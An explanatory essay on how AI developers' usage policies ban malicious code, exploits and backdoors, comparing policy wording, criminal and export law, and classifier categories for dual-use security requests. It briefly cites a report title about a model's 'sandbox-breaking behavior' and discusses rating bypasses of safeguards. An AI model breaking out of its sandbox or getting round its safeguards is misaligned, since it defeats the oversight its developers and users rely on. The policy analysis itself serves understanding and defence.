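# Prohibited-use lists for AI systems: bans on malicious code, exploits and backdoors, and why they are hard to enforce

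## What a prohibited-use list is and what it covers

A prohibited-use list states what people may not do with an AI developer's models. It is usually part of a longer usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes these policies as legally binding bans on using a model for specific purposes. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Libraries, schools, employers and websites set similar rules for shared computers and services long before AI developers did.

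The lists cover many subjects, including weapons, fraud, child abuse, election interference and, commonly, attacks on computer systems. Developers vary in how much space they give to computer attacks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a section of eight items on them, while OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) covers them in a single line about breaching other people's systems or property.

### Security terms

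A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something the owner did not intend to allow. For example, a flaw in a clinic's booking site might show one patient another patient's records. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit written to show that the flaw is real. For the clinic's site, it might fetch one dummy record and stop. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, and an exploit for it is a zero-day exploit.

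Malware is software made to harm, spy on or control a system against its owner's will. Ransomware, the best-known kind, encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that avoids its normal access checks. It can be separate malware or a few lines of code hidden in an otherwise legitimate program. Credential harvesting means collecting other people's passwords, keys or login tokens without permission.

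Much of this is also lawful professional work. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a client's system and then tell the client how they did it. A red team goes further by imitating a real attacker, often without warning the staff responsible for detecting attacks. (AI companies also use the term for people who attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses.) A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find vulnerabilities and report them under published rules. All of these depend on authorisation, which is permission from a system's owner to test or alter it.

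Work is dual use when it helps both defenders and attackers. In a post on the safeguards of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic calls all security capabilities dual use. It argues that legitimate and harmful uses of the riskier ones differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The request itself doesn't reliably show either, since a contracted tester and an attacker can type the same sentence. This accounts for much of the difficulty of enforcing these bans.

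### Fable, Mythos and Astra

Bans on hacking matter more when a model is good at hacking, as three models released in 2026 are. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse. When they flag a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber safeguards lifted. Both models are now at version 5.2, and security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level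 of cyber capability; earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were placed one level down, at High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. The rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, not what an ordinary customer gets.

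### Four documents

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), one team at the company, called Safeguards, designs the usage policy, works with the people who train the model, and runs the systems that detect and punish misuse. A developer's rules are nonetheless spread over up to four documents, which differ in whom they bind and in what happens when someone breaks them.

Anthropic's usage policy binds anyone who submits inputs to its products: users of its apps, developers who build on its models, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and the end users of whatever those developers build. The policy has force under contract law because Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a contract between the user and the company, incorporate it. OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) states that users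 of that product have already agreed to the usage policies, which apply across OpenAI's services.

If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI is less specific, mentioning loss of access and "other penalties", but it offers an appeal. These sanctions are modest compared with what a court could impose for breaking into a computer. The public text also doesn't contain all the rules, because both companies can make exceptions. Anthropic can tailor the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, and OpenAI grants individual partners exemptions case by case.

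The second document, which Klyman calls a model behaviour policy, sets out how the model itself should respond. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Developers implement these policies mainly through training. A model behaviour policy tends to be broader than the usage policy, since a developer may train a model to be polite without forbidding anyone to write rude emails with it. Users cannot breach a model behaviour policy, so if the model helps with something it should have refused, the developer has a training problem, but the user has broken a rule only if they violated the usage policy.

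Klyman's paper treats filters on a model's output as another way to enforce a behaviour policy. By 2026 the rules behind those filters were detailed enough to form a separate document. For Fable 5, Anthropic published a long description of its rules, which sort cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. These rules govern the classifiers, and tripping one usually means that the user gets no answer or gets one from a weaker model. Anthropic also uses classifiers to help decide when to act against an account.

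Anthropic's usage policy and its cyber classifier rules each restrict some activities that the other allows. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block the high-risk category for now, which includes penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties. The usage policy expressly allows this work when the system's owner has authorised it. A professional can therefore comply with the policy and still be blocked, which is presumably why Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The policy also forbids scams and social engineering (tricking people, as opposed to machines), but the cyber classifiers don't block scams unless they involve malware or some other cyber element. Separate classifiers cover some of the activities outside the cyber classifiers' scope.

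The last of the four is the licence of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The licence can contain the same kind of list, and it binds anyone who accepts its terms. But the developer has no account to suspend and, as Klyman points out, few ways to see what people do with a copy on their own machines. If someone breaches the licence, the developer is left with a legal claim of uncertain strength.

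Developers often also publish a model card, a fact sheet that may describe some uses as out of scope. A model card is not an enforceable contract, though it is easy to confuse with a prohibited-use list.

### Why developers write them

Liability is the most obvious motive. More than 40 of the 127 restrictions that Klyman catalogued concern content that may be illegal, including malware, and he takes this as a sign that developers want to reduce their legal exposure. A usage policy shifts responsibility from the developer to the user. Meta's licences for its Llama models make this explicit by requiring users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use. Developers also seem to care about their reputation. Misinformation appeared in more of the policies than child sexual abuse material did, which is hard to explain if developers were ranking uses by harm or legal risk.

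In voluntary commitments to the US government, AI companies agreed to report publicly the domains in which use of their models is appropriate or inappropriate. Some developers have also bound themselves through their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the High and Critical capability levels, rules out deploying a High-capability model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must have safeguards in place during development, regardless of release plans. A written ban is a small part of meeting such a standard, but a company needs one before it can call a use a violation and close the user's account.

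The law requires surprisingly little. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Annex XI*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, lists what the documentation for the authorities must contain, and *Annex XII*, on the European Commission's site, does the same for the companies downstream. Both lists include "the acceptable use policies applicable".

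The EU AI Act requires providers to disclose any acceptable use policy they have, but it doesn't require them to have one. The EU's model documentation form, in a copy hosted by IBF Solutions, requires the provider to link to its policy "or indicate that none exists". Klyman noted in 2024 that the Act does not require companies to enforce their policies or to ban any particular use. Models under a genuinely free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable and widely used models.

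China went further much earlier. Its interim measures of July 2023 require providers to act against illegal use through measures such as warnings, restricted functions and suspension. Guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit.

### How the lists developed

The changelog in OpenAI's policy goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build tweet and Instagram generators. At the time, it vetted applications before launch. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and the following month it dropped the requirement to register applications, saying it would monitor for violations by automated and manual means. This greatly changed the list's purpose, because a reviewer can question an applicant before launch, while violations after launch have to be judged from the traffic.

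By April 2024 there were enough policies for Klyman to compare those of 30 developers, 19 of them based in the United States. He went through each policy line by line and recorded every distinct prohibition, 127 in all. Anthropic's policy had the most, at 69. OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and weapons in only seven. A policy with a short list is not necessarily permissive, because all 30 prohibited generating content that breaks the law.

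The policies often differed. Across the 127 restrictions, Anthropic's policy matched those of the other outside developers whose models Amazon sells through its cloud less than 60 per cent of the time. A cloud company selling models from several developers would have to enforce several different policies at once, and Klyman found little evidence that any were doing so. Some of the disagreement probably comes from his method. He counted two prohibitions as the same only if their language was nearly identical, so developers who banned the same thing in different words could be counted as disagreeing.

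Klyman found very little information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that had contributed to a set of transparency reports, ten disclosed some high-level details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suspected that some companies publish these policies partly as public relations, since an unenforced list places no burden on them. He also worried about strict enforcement. Earlier research had found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, so someone testing a model's safeguards in good faith risked losing their account.

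These findings are more than two years old, and both policies have changed since. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates Anthropic's current version to 12 November 2026. That version now explicitly exempts people who test computer systems with permission. People who test the models themselves have less protection, because Anthropic forbids bypassing its safeguards without prior authorisation and OpenAI still bans "unsolicited safety testing".

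## Wording a ban on malicious code

Because so much security work is dual use, whoever drafts a ban on hacking has to decide what counts as a violation. The ban can name a thing, such as malware, or an act, such as exploiting a vulnerability. It can also depend on whether the system's owner gave permission, what the user intends, or whether anyone suffers damage. Most policies combine these criteria, and the combination determines which honest people the ban restricts and which dishonest people it misses.

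### Five ways to word the ban

A ban on malware prohibits a type of software. The rule is short, nearly everyone understands it, and a reviewer can apply it to a file without knowing much about the person who requested it. But whether software counts as malware depends on what someone made it for. A program that encrypts every file on a disk could be ransomware used by a criminal or a tool the disk's owner uses to protect their privacy. The ban also misses attacks that involve no malicious program, such as when an intruder logs in with a stolen password and copies files using tools already on the machine.

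A ban on an act, such as exploiting a vulnerability, covers attackers whatever tools they use. It also covers researchers who exploit vulnerabilities as part of their work, and it misses anyone who writes an attack tool for others to use. Drafters usually close that gap by adding verbs such as "discover", "develop", "distribute" or "facilitate", but each one also bans more legitimate work. "Discover", for instance, covers everyone who looks for flaws in order to fix them.

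Computer crime laws mostly define offences by a lack of authorisation, which comes closest to distinguishing a criminal hacker from a penetration tester. However, a request can't prove that the user has permission, and the device's owner is not always the person who needs protection. An employer owns the laptop that an employee uses, and an abusive husband may own his wife's phone. A ban based only on the owner's permission would let the employer or the husband spy.

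A ban on malicious purpose is hard to apply accurately because attackers lie about their plans, people can change theirs, and code is often used in ways its author didn't intend. For example, criminals have for years used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for penetration testers.

The most lenient option is to ban only code that causes damage. This permits work by students and researchers whose code never leaves a test machine. But the damage comes after the model has helped, and some serious intrusions, such as secretly reading someone's email for a year, may do little obvious damage.

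### Three requests

Suppose three people ask a model for code. The first suspects that a server they run has a particular flaw and wants a proof of concept to check. The second wants a program that collects the passwords saved on a computer. The third wants a remote-access program that runs hidden from whoever is using the computer. The table shows what happens to each request if the ban has only one element.

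| The ban turns on | Proof of concept for the asker's own server | Program that collects saved passwords | Remote-access program that runs unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact (malware) | Allowed, unless the ban also names exploits | Unclear | Unclear |
| Act (exploiting a vulnerability) | Banned | Allowed, if it needs no vulnerability | Allowed, if it needs no vulnerability |
| Missing authorisation | Allowed | Depends on whose computer it is | Depends on the owner's consent |
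| Purpose | Allowed, if the asker is truthful | Depends on the asker's plans | Depends on the asker's plans |
| Damage | Allowed | Allowed until someone misuses the passwords | Allowed until someone misuses the access |

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities works worst here because it blocks the server owner, who endangers nobody, and allows the two requests that should worry a developer.

Thieves use programs like the password program, which extracts the logins stored in a browser. Password managers do the same thing when they import a new customer's logins, and so do forensic examiners when they search a seized computer.

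Remote-access programs are even harder to classify. A company's IT department may run one on every staff laptop and hide it so that employees don't switch it off. A stalker or an intruder could install the identical program. Whether it is an administration tool or a backdoor depends on the owner's consent. Any consent would be in an employment contract or an email, so nobody can find it by reading the code. Some features suggest misuse, such as hiding from the company's own security software, which an administrator has little reason to do. But a red team might have a good reason to do even that.

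### How Anthropic's text changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) mentioned malware alongside scams and phishing. The June 2024 version still had no section on computer attacks. Two lines in its section on privacy and identity banned gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and violating the security, integrity or availability of any network, device or application. Malware stayed in the section on fraud, which banned generating content for schemes, scams, phishing "or malware that can result in direct financial or psychological harm". Because the malware ban depended on such harm, it would have been hard to apply to spyware that its victim never noticed, although the lines on privacy would probably have covered anyone who used such spyware.

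A separate section of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 15 September 2025. The company's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributed the change to the rise of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Anthropic had released two such tools, Claude Code and Computer Use, and saw a risk of malware creation, cyber attacks and abuse at scale. It also promised to keep supporting work that strengthens security, such as finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.

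The heading in 2025 was "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems", according to the news report *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. The present heading adds "Without Authorization". One item in the section changed in a similar way. In 2025 it banned persistent access tools that work beneath a system's normal security, for example in its firmware, without mentioning permission. It now bans only unauthorised remote-access tools of that kind. Read literally, the old rule covered a laptop maker that built a theft-recovery feature into its firmware, but the new one doesn't if the buyer consents. The section ends with an exemption for security research.

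These changes attracted little notice. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that year's revisions as clarifications, and its opening summary mentions weapons, surveillance, influence operations, health, finance and physical machines, but not computer attacks. Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), which explains the changes to German product teams, also leaves the section on computer attacks out of its table. For people who test systems for a living, however, these changes matter more than most of those in the table.

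### What the research exemption covers

The current section in Anthropic's policy has eight items. Six of them apply only when permission is missing:

- discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities
- gaining access to a system, or raising one's privileges inside it
- making or installing tools that intercept communications or monitor devices
- developing the deep-seated remote-access tools described above
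- making automated tools that compromise many systems at once
- bypassing security controls

The other two have no such condition. The first bans creating or distributing malware, ransomware or other malicious code. The second bans denial-of-service attacks, which disable a service, often by flooding it with traffic. It also bans building tools for such attacks or for managing botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

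The exemption then states that the section does not prohibit lawful security research, testing or tool development if the work is on systems that the user owns or operates, has the owner's authorisation, or falls within the scope of a bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure policy.

The exemption adds almost nothing to the six conditional items, because they never applied to people with permission. If it has any effect, it is on the other two, malware and denial of service. A red team could then write imitation ransomware to test a client's backups, and an engineer could flood her own website to find out how much traffic it can handle. The new heading supports this reading, since "Without Authorization" now appears above all eight items.

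The policy is less clear about publishing code. The malware item bans distributing malicious code as well as creating it, while the exemption covers work "conducted on systems you own or operate" or with someone's permission. Posting a sample on a public website isn't work on anyone's system, so whether a researcher may publish a working sample to help antivirus companies recognise it depends on whether Anthropic considers the sample malicious.

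In other cases, the same phrase covers too much. A criminal who writes ransomware on his own laptop is literally developing a tool on a system he owns. Anthropic surely doesn't mean to exempt him, and the requirement of lawfulness would exclude him in many countries. The exemption should depend on the system the tool is meant for, but it doesn't mention that system.

The exemption also applies only to "this section", and malware is listed again under fraud, alongside scams, extortion, phishing and social engineering. The damage test that line contained in June 2024 has been removed, and no exemption has replaced it. Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as training, and penetration testers often try to talk their way past a client's employees. The computer section allows this work if the client agreed, but the fraud section bans content for phishing and social engineering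 outright.

A reviewer would probably accept that a phishing exercise ordered by the employer isn't fraud. But Anthropic exempts authorised security research in its section on surveillance and not in its section on fraud, so a strict reader could take the omission as deliberate. OpenAI's rules for its ChatGPT agent avoid this problem by listing phishing as an example of deceiving others for financial gain or manipulation, since a training exercise arguably has neither purpose.

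Anthropic's examples for agents are also inconsistent with its main policy. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bans installing malware, backdoors or monitoring software "without authorization", but it bans running commands that attempt privilege escalation or system exploitation unconditionally. The main policy does the reverse, banning malware unconditionally and privilege escalation only without permission. A red team that has an agent attempt privilege escalation on a client's network under a signed contract therefore complies with the policy but contradicts the example. The policy presumably prevails, because Anthropic stated in 2025 that the examples are not meant to replace or supersede it. Still, someone who builds an agent is likely to read the page about agents first, and as Cornelißen points out, that person is responsible under the policy for whatever the agent does.

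### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI bans using its services for "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". The ban includes malicious or abusive cyber activity and attempts to infringe intellectual property. The same wording was already in OpenAI's policy in November 2025.

This ban depends on whose system it is. It mentions neither malware nor authorisation, so the reader has to infer both. A penetration tester works on someone else's system, and her report may well state that she compromised it, so the ban, read literally, forbids her job. Hardly anyone would read it that way, because "breach" and "malicious or abusive" both suggest that permission is missing. But she has no sentence explicitly allowing authorised work to show a nervous client, whereas Anthropic's customers do.

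OpenAI's ban used to be more specific. In 2023 its policy banned generating malware, which it defined as code designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorised access to a computer system. In January 2024 it switched to a ban on unauthorised activities that violate the security of any service or system. The current wording also omits "unauthorised". OpenAI's changelog describes the October 2025 revision as a universal set of policies for all its products, which may explain the brevity. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's ban on malicious code grew from one word in a list about fraud to eight items and an exemption.

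The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans generating or distributing content that facilitates spam, phishing or malware, or that facilitates abuse or disruption of Google's or other people's infrastructure and services. Because the ban covers content, a user can break it without attacking anyone. "Facilitates" is also broad enough that a textbook chapter on how a famous computer worm spread could arguably qualify. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but users can't tell in advance whether it will.

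All three texts allow the server owner's proof of concept. Anthropic's expressly exempts it. OpenAI's doesn't prohibit it because the server doesn't belong to someone else, and Google's doesn't because a proof of concept for one's own machine is neither malware nor a threat to anyone else's service.

The lists cover the password program less directly. None of Anthropic's eight items names credential harvesting, but a program built to steal passwords is malicious code in any ordinary sense, and the privacy section bans collecting private or confidential information without permission. OpenAI's line applies if the computer belongs to somebody else, and Google's applies if the program is malware.

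Anthropic's item on monitoring devices fits the hidden remote-access program best, and it depends on the owner's authorisation. Its item on remote access covers only tools that work beneath a system's normal security, so it doesn't cover an ordinary hidden program. OpenAI and Google would have to decide whether the program is for breaching another's system or whether it is malware, and neither can do so without knowing about consent. The three companies would probably reach the same decisions, but Anthropic's wording has the advantage that users can see which fact the decision depends on.

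### Hacking tools in criminal law

Legislators faced this problem long before AI developers did. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in November 2001. Article 6 requires countries that join to criminalise producing, selling, procuring, importing, distributing or possessing tools for computer crime.

The article combines nearly all the elements above. It covers a program only if someone designed or adapted it primarily for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. The accused must also act intentionally, "without right", and with the intent that somebody use the program for such a crime. A further paragraph excludes liability where the purpose isn't criminal, such as authorised testing or the protection of a computer system. The article also covers passwords and access codes, but without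 the test of primary design. Passwords aren't designed for crime, so liability depends on intent and the lack of right.

The convention's explanatory report gives the drafters' reasons for the word "primarily". They rejected covering only tools designed exclusively for crime as too narrow, because prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool, including lawful ones, and relying on intent alone. They compromised on an objective test of what a program is mainly for, which they expected would usually exclude dual-use tools.

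Section 3A of the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act covers any "article", including any program or data, that a person makes or supplies intending it to be used for a computer offence, whatever it was designed for. It is also a crime to supply an article believing it is likely to be used that way. Anyone who publishes a popular security tool might expect some stranger to misuse it. Guidance for British prosecutors therefore restores design as a factor, with questions such as whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels.

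Germany added section 202c to its criminal code in 2007. It punishes preparing certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. It omits the word "primarily" and the convention's express protection for authorised testing. Security professionals objected that a program has no purpose of its own, and that the law might cover tools they used every day.

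Three people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court: the head of a security company, a university lecturer in computer science, and a private computer user. In May 2009 the court refused to hear their complaints, saying that the law, correctly read, didn't affect them. Its reasons made the law much clearer. Someone must have developed or altered the program with the intention that it serve crime, and that intention must be objectively visible, for instance in the program's design or in the way its maker advertises it. It is not enough that a program is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, so the section doesn't cover ordinary dual-use tools.

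The security company also used real malware, collected from dubious sources, to test its clients' systems. The dual-use argument did not cover this malware, but the court found that the company lacked the intent to prepare a crime because its clients had agreed to the tests. In effect, the judges put back the two protections that the legislature had left out. The drawback is that a would-be attacker who obtains only ordinary testing tools commits no offence under section 202c until he goes further.

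An AI developer can't simply borrow this solution. A court takes months to examine a finished program, often along with its advertising and the defendant's messages, while a developer has to judge a program that doesn't exist yet from a few lines of text. But nobody goes to prison if the developer misjudges a request, so its ban can be broader than a legislature's.

### Export control and intrusion software

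The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, now 42, that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 it added controls aimed at companies that sold surveillance software to repressive governments. The drafters tried to define the controlled software by its technical function, without referring to intent.

Their definition of "intrusion software" covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or modify data, or change the normal execution of a program so that it follows instructions from outside. The definition explicitly excludes some legitimate products, including debuggers and software that administrators or users install to track or recover their equipment. The hidden remote-access program could therefore be intrusion software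 or an excluded asset tracker, depending on who was meant to install it and why, so a definition that was supposed to be technical still depends partly on consent.

The arrangement controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. "Technology" in export law includes technical knowledge, so a researcher who explained an exploit to a software company in another country might have needed a licence. The researcher could have published the same explanation without one, because the controls don't apply to public information. The rule thus made it harder to report a flaw privately, which is more responsible, than to publish it.

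When the US Department of Commerce proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile, and went back to the other member states to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members added clauses about purpose and permission to rules that, four years earlier, had tried to define a dangerous tool by what it does. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which covers sharing information with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an incident. They also narrowed "operation" to "command and control", and exempted software that only delivers updates with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator.

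### Specific rules or a general standard

Lawyers would call Anthropic's eight items rules and OpenAI's single line a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained that lawmakers decide what a rule means before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard means afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply and obey, so Kaplow concluded that rules are the better choice where the same situation comes up often.

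That favours rules for AI. A large developer receives a huge number of security requests, many of them nearly alike, and it would be wasteful to decide from first principles each time whether a request involves breaching someone else's system. Reviewers who share a detailed text are also more likely to treat similar users the same way, and a company can't easily close an account over something its own list permits.

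The main benefit of explicit wording is that users can learn the rules in advance. A tester, for example, can read Anthropic's exemption before she takes on a contract. But Cornelißen warns product teams that their customers or their own legal departments can now hold the wording against them, even where Anthropic regards it as only a clarification.

The argument for a general standard is that lists fall behind new kinds of misuse. On 8 December 2026 Anthropic extended its policy to cover developing new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or solving the mathematical problems on which its security rests. None of the eight items clearly covered this work, because a mathematician can break a cipher on paper without touching anyone's system. Asking whether the owner gave permission doesn't help either, because a public cipher has no owner who could agree to an attack. Anthropic's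 *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* states that the matching safeguards apply even to security professionals the company has verified, and that they may block some permitted work, including number theory and the design of new cryptography.

A general standard would not necessarily have worked better. OpenAI's wording protects "another's system or property", and abstract mathematics is hard to fit under that too. A standard that covered the case in advance would have to be as broad as "do not help anyone cause serious harm", which would give a cryptographer very little guidance.

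Specific rules also help people who want to get around them. If a rule bans remote-access tools that work beneath normal security levels, an attacker can ask for one that works just above them. Both companies combine specific and general wording. Anthropic introduces its eight items with "This includes", so a request that matches none of them can still break the general ban in the heading. OpenAI's line gives malicious cyber activity as an example of something wider.

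The case for specific rules is strongest for a policy's permissions. A professional needs to know before she starts work that she won't lose her account for doing it, and she can only know this if the wording is precise. People who intend harm have no similar claim to know exactly what is banned. A developer could therefore keep the prohibition general and make the permissions detailed. Anthropic's policy comes fairly close to this, but its detailed permission would also have to cover phishing exercises, published samples and agents.

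## Sorting dual-use security work into blocked and allowed categories

Most of Anthropic's ban on computer attacks depends on whether the system's owner gave permission. A human reviewer could ask to see a contract, but a classifier has to decide while the user waits, using only the request, any code that came with it, and the model's answer. If the classifier accepts users' claims of permission, people can get past it by lying, but if it ignores those claims, it has no way to check for the permission the policy requires.

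A developer therefore needs a second, operational list that sorts requests by type of task instead of by permission. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on Anthropic's list for Fable 5 on 3 July 2026, just after the model became available again. The list describes what Anthropic currently intends its classifiers to do, and the company warns that it may change.

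### The four categories

If someone has already identified the flaw in the clinic's booking site that shows one patient another patient's records, asking Fable 5 to fix it is benign use. Searching the site's code for the flaw is low-risk dual use, as long as other models could find it too. Writing an exploit for it is high-risk dual use, and building ransomware that exploits it is prohibited use. All four requests may include the same lines of code, so the classifier has to identify what the user wants to do with the code.

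Prohibited use includes ransomware, the sabotage of power or water systems, and the development of malware such as backdoors. Anthropic may put an activity in this category because it has relatively little direct defensive benefit, is overtly criminal, or contributes to a very high degree of harm. The common test is whether attackers gain far more from the activity than defenders do.

Defenders still need to do some of the blocked activities. Anthropic acknowledges that they regularly evade security software and copy data out of networks, which a red team might do to test whether its client would notice. But *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic's help page for its Opus and Sonnet models, describes the blocked activities as "almost always used maliciously" and includes mass data exfiltration (copying out data in bulk) among its examples. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile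 unless "mass" is meant to exclude the smaller-scale copying that defenders do.

The description for Fable is more candid, and it makes sense if the severity of an attack matters as well as its frequency. Suppose one request in a thousand for some kind of code comes from an attacker. Blocking them all stops one attacker but denies help to 999 defenders. That is worthwhile only if the harm the attacker would do is more than 999 times the benefit to an average defender. This could easily be true for ransomware that spreads by itself, but it probably isn't for a tool that tests a single login page.

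High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, exploit development and privilege escalation. Anthropic says security professionals do this work every day, but it is risky because it deliberately imitates attacks. Anthropic expects to block these activities also, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

Fable's classifiers block both categories, so the boundary between them matters mostly to professionals who want an exception. They can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for looser safeguards, but on Opus and Sonnet models an ordinary application doesn't allow prohibited uses.

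Low-risk dual use is work that tends to be defensive, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or gathering public information about a network. Anthropic does not consider this category highly concerning, but its classifiers block a large fraction of these requests as a safety margin, so that fewer high-risk requests get through. Benign use includes secure coding, installing patches, investigating an intrusion and security education. Anthropic does not intend to block any of this work and regards any blocks as probable false positives.

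Fable 5 did not behave this way when it came out. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* collected complaints from security researchers in June. Matt Suiche found that even asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said the model rejected anything tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Both requests seem benign under the list Anthropic published a few weeks later, so the list is better evidence of what the company wants than of what users will experience.

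### Analysing malware and modifying it

Antivirus companies reverse-engineer malware to work out what it does and how. Anthropic treats this as benign but prohibits developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware. Explaining how malware works helps people detect and remove it, while improving it mainly helps the people who spread it. This boundary is also easier to enforce than one based on permission, because a classifier can check whether the model's answer contains an explanation or a working program.

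Analysts sometimes have to modify malware before they can study it, because some samples won't run properly in a laboratory. The word "debugging" is also ambiguous. It can mean running a suspicious program step by step in a debugger, which is a normal way to reverse-engineer it, or repairing malware for its author. Anthropic lists debugging in general as benign, so the result may depend on whether the classifier recognises the code as malware.

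Reconstructing a malicious program's source code is even harder to classify, because it is a form of reverse engineering but also produces a copy that someone could edit. Anthropic's list doesn't address this case.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic allows a good deal of vulnerability finding but blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It relies on the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm, because the reports tell defenders what to fix and so help them more than they help attackers. The US government has taken a similar position. Exploits are less useful to defenders, who can often fix a flaw without one.

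This argument depends on someone disclosing the flaw. If Fable 5 finds one for an anonymous user who keeps it secret, that user has a zero-day that defenders don't know about. Anthropic also concedes that attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or patches. Withholding the exploit therefore makes an attack take more time and skill, but doesn't necessarily stop it.

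The two tasks also overlap. Some apparent flaws are harmless because no outsider can reach the faulty code, and a researcher may need a proof of concept to find out. A maintainer with many machine-written bug reports also has good reason to ask for one before spending a day on a repair. Anthropic's categories allow Fable to report a flaw but not to write the code that would prove it is real.

### Flaws that other models cannot find

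Anthropic also wants to block what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have. If an attacker could find a flaw with a rival's model, blocking Fable from finding it does little to protect anyone and deprives defenders of a chance to fix it.

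The boundary therefore moves as other models improve. In a draft scale for rating bypasses of its safeguards, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

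If several developers adopted this rule, the least cautious one could set the limit for all of them. Once one company released a model that found a new class of flaws, the others could let their own models find them too. The limit would be especially hard to tighten again after someone released an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

One test result for Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, suggests how much the rule covers. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) relays the result, which Anthropic attributes to an unnamed security firm. One in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. On that evidence, about a sixth of the model's finds would count as high-uplift, and the rest would be permitted.

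In another test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. But the test disabled Opus's safeguards, which are active in the version available to the public. Anthropic's rule doesn't specify whether a "widely available" model's abilities include those its safeguards block.

These averages don't help with an individual request, because nobody can be sure which models would find a flaw until one of them has found it. Anthropic also describes the target as very complex vulnerabilities that typically only top experts can identify, and a classifier might be able to estimate complexity. The disadvantage of using complexity is that defenders most need help with the flaws their other tools miss.

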